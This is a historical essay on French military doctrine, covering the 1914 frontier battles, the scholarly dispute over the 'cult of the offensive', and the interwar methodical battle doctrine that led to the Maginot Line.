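The French First and Second Armies advanced into Lorraine in mid-August. On 16 August General Henri Berthelot, who in practice ran operations at Joffre's headquarters, persuaded Joffre to send the other three armies forward as well. Berthelot thought the Germans were making a serious mistake by swinging through Belgium, and that the French could catch them mid-march. He took two corps from Castelnau, whose task he considered easy. He also assumed that German divisions could march no more than 25 kilometres a day, but some managed 45. Joffre's two attacks had become a general advance by five armies, which did not know what was in front of them.

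All five French armies lost. On 20 August the Germans beat Castelnau at Morhange and Dubail at Sarrebourg. From 21 August Lanrezac's Fifth Army fought the German Second Army on the Sambre until the German Third Army came in on the French flank. On 22 August the French Third and Fourth Armies ran into the German Fourth and Fifth Armies in thick mist in the forests of the Belgian Ardennes, and the nine French corps fought separately, without helping one another. Beckett (2018), in *Reviews*, calls 22 August the bloodiest day in French military history. He puts losses in the Ardennes at 27,000 French and probably 14,000 Germans, while other counts put the French figure above 42,000. Theatrum Belli gives a figure of 200,000 French killed, wounded and missing on the whole front between 20 and 23 August, which looks too high for four days and is nearer the usual totals for the month.

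The worst of these defeats was the 3rd Colonial Division's at Rossignol, a village on the road to Neufchâteau. The division had about 15,000 men, many of them long-serving soldiers who had fought overseas, and belonged to a corps that the army regarded as an elite. At six in the evening on 21 August, the corps commander ordered an advance towards Neufchâteau for the next day. His staff expected no serious fighting on the way. French cavalry should have warned them, but German infantry had pushed two cavalry divisions aside at Longlier, leaving them unable to find out what the Germans were doing. Weapons and Warfare cites a German regimental history's claim that the French cavalry would not fight. That is an enemy's opinion, but German cavalry did do better, and accurately reported the French advance.

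The division marched north in a single column. It crossed the river Semois, passed through Rossignol in the mist and entered the forest beyond, where the leading regiment met German infantry. The French officers took them for a small force and attacked at once with the bayonet, sending in each battalion as it arrived. They could hardly see the defenders, and their own guns, strung out along the road behind them, could not help. Meanwhile, a second German column reached the high ground to the south-east and fired on the bridge over the Semois, cutting off the troops around Rossignol from the rest of the corps. The neighbouring French corps, which should have covered that side, was late and was fighting its own battle.

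By evening the Germans had surrounded the village and destroyed the division. Its commander, General Raffenel, and one of his brigade commanders, General Rondony, were dead. Rickard (2007), in *Battle of the Ardennes, 20-25 August 1914*, puts the division's losses at 11,000 of its 15,000 men. The Germans lost between 3,500 and 4,000. Two days later the French Third and Fourth Armies fell back to the Meuse.

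By the time the first battalion charged, the division was already on one road, in fog, with a river behind it and a German corps around it. The bayonet charges in the forest fit the popular story of 1914, and they clearly got many of its men killed. More careful infantry tactics would have saved some of them, though probably not the division, and far more would have survived if the division had known the Germans were there.

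### Doctrine as the cause

*No other law* (1987), the RAND paper, gives the purely doctrinal explanation. It treats the French army as an example of what happens when the best people, with the best intentions, choose a completely wrong doctrine. Evidence for this explanation also comes from outside the regulations. Lieutenant-Colonel Montaigne, a popular military writer, held up the Japanese readiness to die in Manchuria as a model for Frenchmen. On the day war broke out, a cadet at the Saint-Cyr military academy led his fellows in an oath to make their first charge in plumed hats and white gloves.

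House (2012), a doctoral thesis on the Ardennes campaign that became the book *Lost Opportunity*, traced the French failure to each side's preparations before the war. According to Roberts, in *Book Review*, House found that historians had distorted Grandmaison's views and that Grandmaison's ideas came too late to take root in the army. Roberts adds that House found French and German tactical doctrine remarkably similar, although French officers were confused about how to apply theirs. Marril (2014), in *L'offensive à outrance*, calls the all-out offensive a doctrine shared by all the great military powers. If both sides held much the same doctrine, it can explain why the fighting was so bloody, but it cannot easily explain why the French lost three men for each German at Rossignol.

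This argument is strong against the idea that Grandmaison had taught the infantry to charge, but weaker against the idea that he influenced the high command. He had lectured to staff officers about armies, and his ideas could affect a campaign even if they appealed only to the few men around Joffre. Sending five armies forward before anyone knew where the enemy was looks very much like the imprudence he had recommended. No document proves that Berthelot got the idea from him, and an impatient man could have thought of it himself. Still, the best case for blaming doctrine probably rests on the decisions made at headquarters rather than on how the troops fought in the forest.

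### Training and guns

House found the greatest disparity between the armies in training, especially among commanders. The other comparisons also favour the Germans:

| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Training camps large enough for a corps | 4 | 22 |
| Career non-commissioned officers per infantry company | 8 or 9 | 18 to 20 |
| Machine guns, August 1914 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| Light field guns, August 1914 | 3,800 | 6,000 |

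German units spent at least three weeks a year in camp, while only a third of French regiments went at all. French conscripts also did chores that the Germans paid civilians to do, so a captain rarely had more than half his company on exercise. Captains got used to shouting orders to 80 quiet men, but in August 1914 they had to lead about 300 under shellfire. Until 1909, the autumn manoeuvres stopped at midday so that the men could find lunch and somewhere to sleep. Henri Bleys, a sergeant at Morhange, wrote in his diary that his nervous men often fired at other French soldiers but aimed too high.

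The law of 1913 extended military service from two years to three, but it brought in more recruits than the army had instructors to train. House found that some reserve formations were better prepared in August 1914 than the regular divisions. Training does not explain everything, since the colonial troops at Rossignol were among the most experienced in the army, though their experience in small wars overseas was poor practice for moving a whole division and its artillery.

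Theatrum Belli cites the British stand at Mons on 23 August as proof of the value of training and calls it a great victory. That overstates the result, because the British retreated soon afterwards. They were also defending, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from their excellent shooting and how much from not having to advance.

Historians disagree more sharply about heavy guns. German observers of the Russo-Turkish war of 1877–78 had noticed that light shells did little harm to men in trenches, so the German army developed a 15-centimetre howitzer. After Manchuria it gave its field forces many more heavy guns. French artillerymen did not draw the same lesson. They relied on the quick-firing 75-millimetre gun, and their 1910 regulations described long range and large calibres as useless. Smith and colleagues write that the French had practically no heavy artillery, and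 that this contributed to their collapse. But House found that in the Ardennes the French had more heavy howitzers than the Germans and deployed them badly. Both can be true, because the Germans were well ahead in heavy artillery overall. In the Ardennes, at least, numbers mattered less than how the armies used their heavy guns, and the Germans had posted officers forward to direct the fire.

Machine guns deserve less blame than they usually get. The Germans had been slow to give them to their infantry regiments, and one German reserve regiment in the Ardennes had none. Goya (2014) points out in *L'armée française et la révolution militaire de la Première Guerre mondiale* that in the recent wars in Manchuria and the Balkans, the armies had too few machine guns for observers to measure their full effect.

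### Intelligence and improvised orders

French headquarters had good information and wasted much of it. Its intelligence service had broken a German cipher, and by 12 August it could supply a complete outline of the German army. Before Morhange it intercepted messages from several large German formations opposite Castelnau's Second Army. Berthelot dismissed the report and kept saying that the Second Army had nobody in front of it. Castelnau's three corps met four German corps. Many generals also distrusted their airmen, and Foch, who commanded a corps under Castelnau, called them jokers. On 14 August Joffre had also withdrawn the cavalry scouting for the armies in Lorraine so that it could exploit the victory he expected there.

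Much of this comes from Theatrum Belli, whose account relies on Castelnau's papers and plainly favours him, so it may be unfair to Berthelot. House's work is more favourable to the plan itself. As Beckett reports, Joffre did bring superior forces against a weak point in the German line on 22 August. At Neufchâteau the French outnumbered part of a German reserve corps by as much as six to one, and at Maissin-Anloy a whole French corps faced three regiments and could have turned the German flank. In both places the French commanders failed to press their advantage, and apparently never realised they had one. This counts against the view that the French lost because they attacked too readily, since a little more boldness at Neufchâteau might have won the battle.

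On 24 August Joffre blamed his soldiers, telling the war minister that his corps had not shown the offensive qualities he had hoped for, despite their superior numbers. According to Theatrum Belli, the five armies together had no such superiority. That does not rule out a local one in the Ardennes.

The improvised orders also weaken the charge that France was preparing for the previous war. That charge holds only if France had made a commitment that was slow or expensive to change, and the offensive of August 1914 was neither. Joffre's directive was six months old, the Ardennes attack was six days old, and he could have cancelled either by telegram. He could not change his troops' training or their supply of modern heavy guns in a week. The shortage of guns was partly due to a mistaken idea of the next war, but the poor training was due more to tight budgets and too few camps.

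### The Charmes gap and the Marne

Castelnau's army won a battle within a week of its defeat at Morhange. The Germans pursued it towards the Charmes gap, an opening between the fortresses of Toul and Épinal. Castelnau had taken all 21 of his army's aircraft under his own command and used them to find out where the Germans were heading. He then struck them in the flank. On 25 August Bavarian regiments attacked near Nancy in close ranks, without artillery support, with flags flying and their colonels in front, sabre in hand. French 75 mm guns fired at them at point-blank range. General von Gebsattel, who commanded their corps, wrote that it was "ruined" by evening.

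Castelnau's men had the same doctrine and training as on 20 August, but they were now mostly defending, on ground they knew, against an enemy their general and gunners could see. This is evidence against the idea that French soldiers in 1914 were hopelessly mistrained, or that French doctrine was uniquely foolish. It does not vindicate the offensive, because the attacker lost both times in Lorraine, as one would expect if both armies had underestimated the difficulty of attacking. Castelnau had wanted to begin the war with a defence followed by a counterattack, and he fought that way at Charmes.

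The Battle of the Marne, from 5 to 12 September, again complicates the judgment of the offensive doctrine, because the French and the British attacked there and won. Joffre had moved troops by rail from Lorraine to the Paris area and dismissed many of his generals. The Germans had marched for weeks and were short of divisions, and their armies had lost touch with one another. Beckett notes that German commanders made some of the same mistakes the French had made in the Ardennes two weeks earlier.

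## Why armies chose the offensive: the dispute since 1984

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia also opened the war by attacking, so the lectures of Foch and Grandmaison cannot be the whole explanation. The modern dispute about why all these armies attacked began in the summer of 1984, when the American journal International Security published a group of articles headed "The Great War and the Nuclear Age". In his article there on the cult of the offensive, Stephen Van Evera blamed a mistaken belief that conquest was easy. The political scientist Jack Snyder, in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive* (1984), blamed the armies' own interests. The British historian Michael Howard, in *Men against Fire* (1984), argued that the generals had understood modern firepower fairly well and accepted the losses.

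### A mistaken belief in easy conquest

The cult of the offensive, as Van Evera uses the term, was a belief about war in general as well as a military doctrine. Soldiers, politicians and the public in much of Europe thought that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. In fact, rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had been strengthening the defence for decades. Van Evera took from international relations theory five dangers that grow when governments think attack is easy:

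1. Expansion: conquest looks cheap and safety looks scarce, so governments want more territory and tighter alliances.
2. Pre-emption: the side that mobilises or strikes first gains more by it, so each side wants to go first.
3. Preventive war: a country that expects to fall behind its rivals has more reason to fight now.
4. Reckless diplomacy: governments bluff more and present each other with accomplished facts, because the prizes are bigger.
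5. Secrecy: governments hide their plans and grievances more carefully, so other governments misjudge them.

An invented example shows the second danger. Two countries each have 100,000 men on their common border, and one of them can bring up another 30,000 by mobilising two days early. The extra men could win the war if an attacker needs only a quarter more men than the defender to break through, but they are worth little if he needs three times as many. Generals who believe the lower figure will hurry to mobilise even if it is wrong.

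Van Evera found the belief in the offensive in many countries. The Kaiser told departing troops in August 1914 that they would be home before the leaves fell. Émile Driant, a French deputy, declared in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war. The British general R. C. B. Haking thought the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". Even some Belgian officers wanted to attack. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years.

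Quotations like these show that such talk was common, but an emperor's words to men he is sending to war are weak evidence of what his planners privately expected. Van Evera accepts that German leaders sometimes used security as an excuse for expansion. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who ran the foreign office, admitted in 1910 that nobody would start a war if Germany did not. Van Evera answers that the German public sincerely felt unsafe and urged the government on.

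Some advocates of attack understood the new weapons. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a German general and popular author, thought that defence was the stronger form of fighting but that attack was far better for conducting a war as a whole. He could therefore accept the evidence from the war in Manchuria about the strength of trenches and still favour invading France.

Snyder disagreed with Van Evera about pre-emption. Van Evera's evidence includes Joffre's warning to the French cabinet in late July 1914 that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Van Evera also points out that governments took some of their first mobilisation measures in secret, though he admits that nobody can be certain of their motives. Snyder replied that armies assembled well back from the frontier so that a surprise attack could not overwhelm them. The powers also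 mobilised at different times, and did not race to mobilise when Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum to Serbia. He made a partial exception for Russia, which feared a sudden German attack on France. Snyder's argument is probably stronger, because Joffre was warning about losing ground near the border, not about losing the war.

A weaker version of Van Evera's theory is easier to defend. The Strategy Bridge's *A Cult of Lethality?* (2018) says it is an exaggeration to claim that foolishly aggressive doctrines caused the war, but holds them largely responsible for the deaths in the war's first months. It puts French casualties in Plan XVII and the Battle of the Frontiers at nearly a million, which is closer to the French total for all of 1914.

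### The interests of armies

Snyder thinks armies favour attack because it suits them as organisations. A promise of quick victory brings them prestige and money. An attacker can also follow his own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's, and a short, decisive war leaves diplomats and politicians little room to interfere. Civilians can usually restrain this preference, but Snyder argues that by 1914 they had stopped doing so in Germany, France and Russia, for a different reason in each country.

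In France the reason was the Dreyfus affair. An army court convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of spying in 1894, and the fight to clear him divided the country until 1906. Before the affair, the army had worked reasonably well with civilian leaders and accepted three-year service and war plans that mixed attack and defence. Afterwards, republicans saw the army as disloyal, while officers thought politicians were meddling in its affairs. Louis André, the new war minister, appointed commanders for their politics and reduced officers' powers of punishment. The government also cut military service to two years and wanted reservists to do more.

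Nearly everyone agreed that briefly trained conscripts could hold a position but that only well-drilled, long-serving troops could attack. An army that wanted to keep long service therefore had a strong reason to insist on attacking. Captain Georges Gilbert had already made the case for the offensive, and Grandmaison's circle took it up again. In Snyder's account, Joffre and other senior officers then used their ideas against General Michel, whose plan relied on reservists. By 1913 Joffre had his law requiring three years' service. Snyder titled one of the French chapters in *The Ideology of the Offensive* "Offensive Strategy as an Institutional Defense".

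This explains why the change came when it did, and why the army was so hostile to a general who had guessed the German route correctly. But it shows only that the army gained from the doctrine, and officers may have believed in it sincerely. An officer who thought France had to attack would have asked for longer service, so belief in the offensive could have led to that demand rather than the reverse.

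The German evidence is harder to explain innocently. Schlieffen's war games showed that the French could defeat his invasion by moving troops by rail. Other games, around 1900, showed that a small German force could hold off a French attack, which would have left most of the army free to fight Russia. The general staff's 1912 test of a full attack on Russia was not an honest one. According to Snyder, the staff added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French side and gave the German defenders in the west unrealistically few men. The French broke through, and the staff could say that Germany had to attack France first.

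In Russia, one group of generals wanted to attack Germany and another wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. No civilian was powerful enough to choose between them, so Russia attacked both with too few men for either. It is a little suspicious that three different political failures produced the same kind of plan within about twenty years. Snyder answers that armies read one another's books and copy the armies they respect, and that one country's offensive plans make its neighbours more aggressive.

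### Getting men through fire

Howard explains the choice of the offensive without assuming that the generals were ignorant or self-interested. He argues that they knew the evidence from Manchuria well and concluded that victory would require heavy losses. Cosson cites him on the point that commanders in 1914 had the Russo-Japanese War in mind more than any other. They worried about whether their own men would bear such losses. Library of Social Science reports Howard's view that the doctrine of attacking regardless of losses grew out of this morale problem, which was worse because reservists would make up so much of the army.

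Howard's argument accounts for the officers who described modern battle accurately and still recommended attack, as Foch did in 1911. It does less to show that they were right about the losses a successful attack would require. The Spectator's 1921 review *The Russo-Japanese War* described how some of Japan's best divisions repeatedly attacked the Russian centre at Mukden without effect. Once or twice the Japanese did blast a way through with heavy artillery. Bailey similarly argues that armies studying the war neglected its most obvious lessons about material because they were so taken with the idea that morale mattered three times as much as material strength.

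Antulio Echevarria, an American military historian, defends the planners more fully. In *Tomorrow's Army* (1998) he calls the story of officers stubbornly refighting the last war a caricature. Military writers in Britain, France, Germany and the United States agreed that modern weapons had made the ground in front of a defender deadly for 1,000 metres or more, and they worked hard to find a way across it. They assumed that well-directed fire might make the crossing possible, and that armies could not win decisively without it. The regulations of the other three countries therefore called for the same kind of dispersed advance as the French ones, with every available gun firing at the decisive point.

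Echevarria argues in *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002) that officers emphasized morale to "make man worthy of machine". They wanted soldiers steady enough to match the power of the new weapons, but did not think courage alone could beat machine guns.

Echevarria thinks they wrongly assumed that winning the exchange of fire would be enough. They gave too little thought to defences several lines deep, or to what an army should do after breaking into them. They could not easily have discovered this in peacetime, because they had no large live-fire manoeuvres to learn from. The recent wars gave mixed evidence, because Japanese attacks often succeeded when heavy guns and machine guns supported them. Technology was also changing so quickly that Western armies completed twice as many revisions of their doctrine in the last quarter of the nineteenth century as in the previous 75 years.

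All this fits the sober French regulations of 1913 and 1914 very well. It does not explain the war plans, because an army can also win by letting the enemy cross the deadly ground first and then counterattacking. Castelnau proposed this before the war and did so at the Charmes gap. Echevarria also says that the planners' assumptions appeared valid for most of the first eight weeks in the west. That is hard to accept about the French planners after 22 August, though the Germans, who were still advancing, might have agreed.

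Cosson gives a more everyday explanation, the difficulty of training recruits. The law of 1905 made service universal but cut it to two years, so officers had less time to train a more varied set of recruits. Modern methods that relied on each soldier's initiative were available, but officers found them complicated and a threat to their authority. *Offensive à outrance*, which Cosson considers primarily a way of training men, was much simpler. Recruits learned to rush forward with the bayonet and perhaps to fire toward the enemy. The doctrine also offered a way to win before the armies could dig in, and it restored officers' confidence after years of political attacks.

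Cosson and Snyder are hard to reconcile. In Snyder's account, the army preached attack because only long-serving soldiers could carry it out. If two-year conscripts could learn it, the army was undermining its own case for a third year of service. Perhaps the two are describing different people, since generals in Paris could campaign for longer service while captains made do with the recruits they had. Cosson's explanation also fits what officers taught better than what the army printed, because the infantry regulations of April 1914, with their scattered groups and delegated control, were complex.

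### Promises to allies

In *1914 Revisited* (1986), the political scientist Scott Sagan objects that explanations based on military interests leave out the political reasons for attacking. He points out that each power had an ally it could not protect by staying on the defensive. Russia had to attack Austria-Hungary to help Serbia, and Germany had to attack Russia to help Austria-Hungary. If the French had stayed behind their forts, Germany could have left a small force facing them and defeated Russia, and France would then have had to fight Germany alone. Even a French government that wanted no German territory would have needed an army that could attack. Sagan adds that France had a defensive strategy in 1938 and 1939, when it could do little for its allies in eastern Europe.

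Sagan also denies that the offensives were hopeless. In his view, no period simply favours attack or defence, and the important measure is how many men an attacker needs for each defender. He thinks Plan XVII was likely to fail, but the German plan avoided the French forts and came close to taking Paris. Its timing depended on circumstances such as slow Russian mobilisation and the chance to seize the railway junction at Liège.

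Van Evera later accepted part of this, writing that countries can need offensive forces to defend their allies. But France planned to wait and then counterattack for nearly twenty years after the Franco-Russian alliance of 1892, so something else must have changed around 1911. Cosson's explanation partly supports Sagan. A new German army law in 1912 made a joint attack with Russia seem more urgent, and from 1911 to 1913 the French government and the general staff agreed about it, which was rare. Their agreement fits poorly with Snyder's argument that the army used the offensive to defend itself against civilians.

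Under the alliance, France had to attack soon enough to help Russia, but it could still have waited to see where the Germans were going. Joffre gave up much of that freedom in 1913 when he promised the Russians an offensive within eleven days. Germany fits Sagan's theory less well. It sent most of its army against France, and the Austro-Hungarians complained that they would get too little help against Russia.

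The participants also disagreed about American nuclear strategy. Its critics cited 1914 as a warning against weapons aimed at the other side's forces, because such weapons might tempt each side to strike first. Sagan drew nearly the opposite lesson, that the United States needed such weapons to make its promises to its allies believable. Both were using a war seventy years old to prepare for the next one. This doesn't make either wrong about 1914, but it probably encouraged them to look for one general lesson in the plans of several very different armies.

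### What German leaders expected

Keir Lieber, an American political scientist, disputes the central claim of Van Evera's theory in *The New History of World War I* (2007). He argues that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open", wanting to dominate Europe and expecting the war to be long and bloody. If he is right, a mistaken belief that conquest would be easy cannot explain the behaviour of Germany, which he holds most responsible for the war.

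Much of the evidence comes from research by the German historian Stig Förster. By 1890 the elder Moltke, who had beaten France in 1870, thought a repeat of that quick victory extremely unlikely, because every country could now use railways to bring up troops. Schlieffen and his staff shared many of these worries. Lieber adds that Schlieffen's war games never produced a reliable way to defeat France, and he reads the younger Moltke's decision to leave the Netherlands alone as preparation for a long war. Some of the officers who argued hardest for war expected a long one. The German military was pleased when Russia mobilised in July 1914, because Germany could now present its own war as defensive.

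Unlike most historians, Lieber also accepts much of Zuber's argument that no Schlieffen Plan existed, but his evidence about a long war does not depend on that argument. A more serious difficulty for Lieber is that planners can fear a long war and still stake everything on a short one. War on the Rocks' *The Great War* notes that both sides planned short, decisive campaigns in 1914. An article in The Spectator (1997) says the younger Moltke feared "risking all on a single throw", but by 1914 argued for the gamble because Germany's chances were getting worse. His reasoning closely resembles preventive war, the third of Van Evera's dangers, even though he had few illusions that the war would be easy.

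Snyder replied to Lieber in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008). Its full title puts the "New" in "New History" in inverted commas, and Snyder had indeed already dealt with some of the same evidence in 1984. He had written that Schlieffen and Moltke both saw the plan's weaknesses, including poor supply, too few troops and the likelihood of making new enemies in Belgium. The early drafts discuss these problems, but the later ones leave them out, although nobody had solved them. Snyder's explanation, summed up in his chapter title "The 'Necessary' Is Possible", is that German officers were so sure they needed a quick victory that they came to treat it as achievable.

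This account is consistent with both the private fears and the confident plans, so it explains the German evidence better than simple ignorance does. It is less able to explain the officers who expected years of slaughter and wanted war anyway. Explaining their position seems to require Lieber's emphasis on what Germany hoped to gain.

### Which war was the previous one?

Whether the generals of 1914 prepared for the previous war depends on which war that was. The last time France had fought another great power was in 1870. The most recent war between great powers anywhere was the one in Manchuria, which French officers had only watched or read about. The four conditions give different results for the two:

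| Condition | Previous war: 1870 | Previous war: 1904–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed model | Partly met | Partly met |
| Costly commitment | Met for training and guns, not for the orders of August 1914 | The same |
| Relevant difference | Met | Mostly not met |
| Failure caused by that difference | Met for the scale of the losses, doubtful for the defeats | Mostly not met |

French officers drew on 1870 by trying to fight like that war's winners. They expected great battles early on and thought the side that waited would lose. But if Snyder or Sagan is right, the army's wish to keep long terms of service, or the need to help Russia, also pushed France towards attack, and neither motive came from an earlier war. It is much clearer how war had changed by 1914, when magazine rifles, smokeless powder and quick-firing guns made it far more dangerous to cross open ground than in 1870.

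The last condition is the weak point. Modern firepower explains why so many men died in August 1914, but the Germans faced it too, with much the same tactical doctrine, and they won most of the battles. French defeats like Rossignol owed more to poor scouting, weak training and hasty orders. The charge is therefore fair as an explanation of the casualties, but it explains only a small part of why France lost those battles.

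If the previous war was the one in Manchuria, the charge largely fails, because the next war was so similar, with trenches, barbed wire, hidden riflemen and battles that lasted days. One important difference was that the Japanese could usually march round the end of the Russian line, whereas by late 1914 the trenches in the west ran from Switzerland to the sea. But that affected the later deadlock, not the battles of August. The French would have done better to copy Manchuria more closely, with more heavy guns and more digging. Their mistake was to take Japan's victories as support for what they already believed.

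The charge of planning for the previous war may fit the German army better than the French one. In Snyder's account, the campaigns of 1866 and 1870 inspired Schlieffen's plans for a rapid encirclement, and by 1914 Germany could not mobilise without starting the attack. France had bungled its mobilisation in 1870, but before the Marne Joffre used the railways much as Schlieffen had foreseen in his war games. Sagan blames the German failure mainly on the younger Moltke's decision to divert forces to Alsace and Lorraine, so its cause is still in dispute. But the elder Moltke had seen the danger in the railways more than twenty years earlier.

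## 1919 to 1936: French doctrine after 1918 and the building of the Maginot Line

France won the First World War but came out of it much weaker. Out of a population of some 40 million, about 1.4 million soldiers had died and, according to The Spectator's *The greatest military folly of modern times* (2025), another three million had been wounded. Germany had about 70 million people, and most of the fighting had taken place outside its borders. In France, the retreating Germans had flooded mines and dismantled factories. Recovering Alsace and Lorraine also created a problem, because iron mines and steelworks that France would need in another war now lay close to the frontier.

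French leaders expected to lose another long war with Germany if they fought it alone. Ng points out in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”* that the wartime alliance with Britain and the United States lapsed soon after the peace. France's remaining allies were Belgium and the new states of eastern Europe. The French therefore planned to stop the first German attack and then hold on while more allies joined them, factories turned to war work and a blockade wore Germany down. The war they planned for was close to the long one Bloch had predicted, except that they aimed to win it.

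The army that had to stop the first attack was getting smaller and less experienced. Parliament cut military service from three years to two in 1921, to 18 months in 1923 and to one year in 1928 (Doughty, *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, 1974). Under French law, the active army existed to train men rather than to fight. In a war, most soldiers would be reservists, some in their forties, who needed two or three weeks to report, collect their equipment and join their units. A German force that attacked without warning could reach the mines of Lorraine before they were ready. The supply of recruits was also about to fall, because so few children were born in France during the First World War that the yearly intakes of 1936 to 1940 would be only about half their normal size.

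### What the army took from 1914–18

The army set down its main lessons from the war in a manual for commanders of large formations, the *Instruction provisoire du 6 octobre 1921 sur l'emploi tactique des grandes unités* (Ministère de la guerre, 1930). It was still reprinting the manual in 1930 and did not replace it until 1936. Although the text was labelled "provisional", it had great authority, and Doughty notes that people often called it the "Gospel of the Army".

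The man behind it was Marshal Philippe Pétain, who had defended Verdun in 1916 and commanded the French armies from May 1917. Pétain liked to say that the cannon conquers and the infantry occupies. Foch had once tried to prove that faster-firing weapons helped the attacker, but by the 1930s the accepted view was nearly the reverse. The poet Paul Valéry, welcoming Pétain into the Académie française in January 1931, claimed that four resolute men could hold off a thousand.

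The manual also settled an old argument about who should give orders on the battlefield. *Au contact* (Passmore, 2026) traces this argument through the war, beginning in August 1914, when French infantry scattered into small groups without waiting for permission because men in close ranks were dying. Headquarters accepted the change in stages. In 1917, after failed offensives and mutinies, Pétain approved small groups built around a light machine gun, but he imposed many rules on them. He admired the theories of Henri Fayol and F. W. Taylor, then fashionable in the war factories, that managers should plan the work and each worker should carry out a limited task. He also refused to copy the Germans, who had gathered their best soldiers into special assault regiments. Those regiments wore themselves out against ordinary French divisions in the German offensives of 1918, which seemed to prove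 him right.

The instructions and accompanying infantry manuals kept this compromise. Each platoon had three combat groups, which were not allowed to improvise. Many generals thought even this gave the groups too much freedom. In 1925, five of the eight senior corps commanders the army consulted objected that reserve sergeants could not lead such groups.

The French did study the war, but they gave more weight to some parts of it than others. According to Theatrum Belli, the infantry regulations divided an attack into approach, contact, assault, and then either holding the ground or exploiting the success. The model was a single attack, the Allied offensive of 8 August 1918, against German troops who were already exhausted. Major Bouchacourt, a French officer who wrote about infantry tactics, described one division that day as having 120 field guns on a front of 1,200 metres, one for every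 ten metres, as well as seven groups of heavier artillery. Training based on this example would teach an army to wait for similar artillery support before attacking.

### A methodical battle, step by step

French officers called the result *bataille méthodique*, or methodical battle. Infantry, tanks and artillery advanced together in short steps, and a senior commander fixed the timing of each step in advance. The table below uses illustrative figures for an invented attack by one division to show why the method was slow.

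| Time | Infantry and tanks | Artillery |
|---|---|---|
| Days before | Move up at night | Plots targets, lays telephone lines, stocks shells |
| 04:00–06:00 | Wait at the starting line | Bombards the first German position |
| 06:00–07:00 | Advance 1.5 km | Fires just ahead of them |
| 07:00–08:00 | Halt and regroup | Takes new targets from observers |
| 08:00–09:00 | Advance to 3 km | Fires just ahead of them |
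| 09:00–10:00 | Halt and regroup | Takes new targets |
| 10:00–11:00 | Advance to 4.5 km | Fires just ahead of them |
| 11:00 to nightfall | Halt and dig in | Moves forward, a few batteries at a time |

The range of the guns causes the long halt at eleven o'clock. Guns with a range of 8 kilometres, placed 3 kilometres behind the starting line, can hit targets up to 5 kilometres beyond it. The infantry's next objective is 6 kilometres out, so the guns have to move before the infantry can attack. They then need fresh shells and new telephone lines. The division therefore advances only 4.5 kilometres in the day.

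Suppose the Germans in front of this division run away at eleven. The French infantry are unopposed, but they still halt on schedule because the officers on the spot have no authority to change the timetable. German reserves 60 kilometres away, in lorries moving at 20 kilometres an hour, can be in position by mid-afternoon, and the next morning the French have to start again with another bombardment.

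French doctrine deliberately kept decisions about movement and artillery with senior commanders. Ng quotes a passage from the 1936 instructions in which the command sets the average speed of the attack, the length of the halts and who may order the troops to move again. Commanders at divisional level and above controlled the artillery, and the artillery regulations of 1926 called it "an abdication of command" to distribute all of it to lower units. This let a general concentrate many guns on one place, but a battalion that met an unexpected machine gun had to ask for help through several headquarters, usually by telephone, and wait for an answer.

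General André Beaufre, who studied at the staff college between the wars, later complained that the doctrine reduced everything to "a mathematical sum". Commander Gerard Roncolato of the US Navy made a similar criticism in *Methodical Battle Didn't Work Then Won't Work Now* (1996). He argued that the French drew the method from the First World War and suffered for its rigidity in the Second, and he feared that American officers were doing the same with their quick victory over Iraq in 1991.

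The French still had good reasons for the method. Infantry who outran their artillery in the First World War had died in huge numbers, and France could not sustain such losses again. Half-trained reservists would also find it easier to follow a timetable than to improvise. If the enemy moved at the same pace, the delays would not matter much.

Defence was similar. The army was to hold a continuous front, and if the enemy broke through, reserves would first seal off the breach and only then counterattack. This doctrine depended heavily on a guess about how fast an enemy would advance in the next war. If the French needed twelve hours to assemble those reserves, an enemy advancing 5 kilometres a day would still be nearby when they arrived, but one in motor vehicles could already be far past them.

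### Dissent and the revision of 1936

When General Maxime Weygand succeeded Pétain in 1931 as the army's designated wartime commander, he asked senior officers about the 1921 instructions and found widespread dissatisfaction with their rigidity. He did not manage to revise them, but his successor, General Maurice Gamelin, did. Some officers also rebelled against rules by turning to divining. Passmore found that many of them believed in radiesthesia, which used pendulums to try to detect troop movements, and that it appealed to men who thought war was an art and depended on a commander's inner conviction.

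The instructions of 1936 still recommended careful preparation against a well-established enemy, but against a less settled one they now put "sudden and brutal action" ahead of detailed preparation. A commentator in the newspaper *La France militaire* saw progress but regretted that the army had not accepted that more centralised command meant less speed and surprise. Captains and lieutenants argued in the infantry journal for giving small groups more freedom, and the infantry regulations of 1938–39 largely adopted their view. But French industry could not produce the new weapons in time, and many reservists had trained under the old rules, since teaching a new method took much longer than printing it, as it had with the regulations of 1914.

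### The decision to fortify

For most of the 1920s, the French planned to attack. Their troops occupied the Rhineland, the part of western Germany next to France and Belgium, and the peace treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men. In the early plans, French and Belgian forces would advance from the Rhineland to meet the Poles and Czechs and cut Germany in two. Until 1929, French generals thought a defensive war unlikely, according to History Today's review of Kevin Passmore's *The Maginot Line*.

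But the occupation of the Rhineland was temporary, and the last French troops left in June 1930. After that, the army would have to defend France's own frontier with recruits who served for only a year. This explains the forts better than nostalgia for the trenches does, and it also explains why planning sped up in the second half of the 1920s.

The generals had argued about fortification for years before that. Some wanted separate strongholds with gaps an army could attack through, and others preferred a continuous defensive position. Several commissions studied the question, though the one under Joffre lasted only two months, according to Pôle Jean Moulin. Progress came after Paul Painlevé, a mathematician and former prime minister, became war minister in 1925. In 1927 the army's senior council agreed on fortified regions with large artillery forts at the most sensitive points and infantry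 shelters in between. The plan covered three regions: Metz, the river Lauter and Belfort (Académie de Nantes, 2025).

The memory of Verdun helped the supporters of forts. Pétain had rotated divisions through the battle, so most of the army had fought there, and Ng argues that these soldiers remembered how forts like Douaumont and Vaux let a few men hold up whole divisions. Verdun was also a warning, because the Germans had captured Douaumont early in the battle when it was almost undefended.

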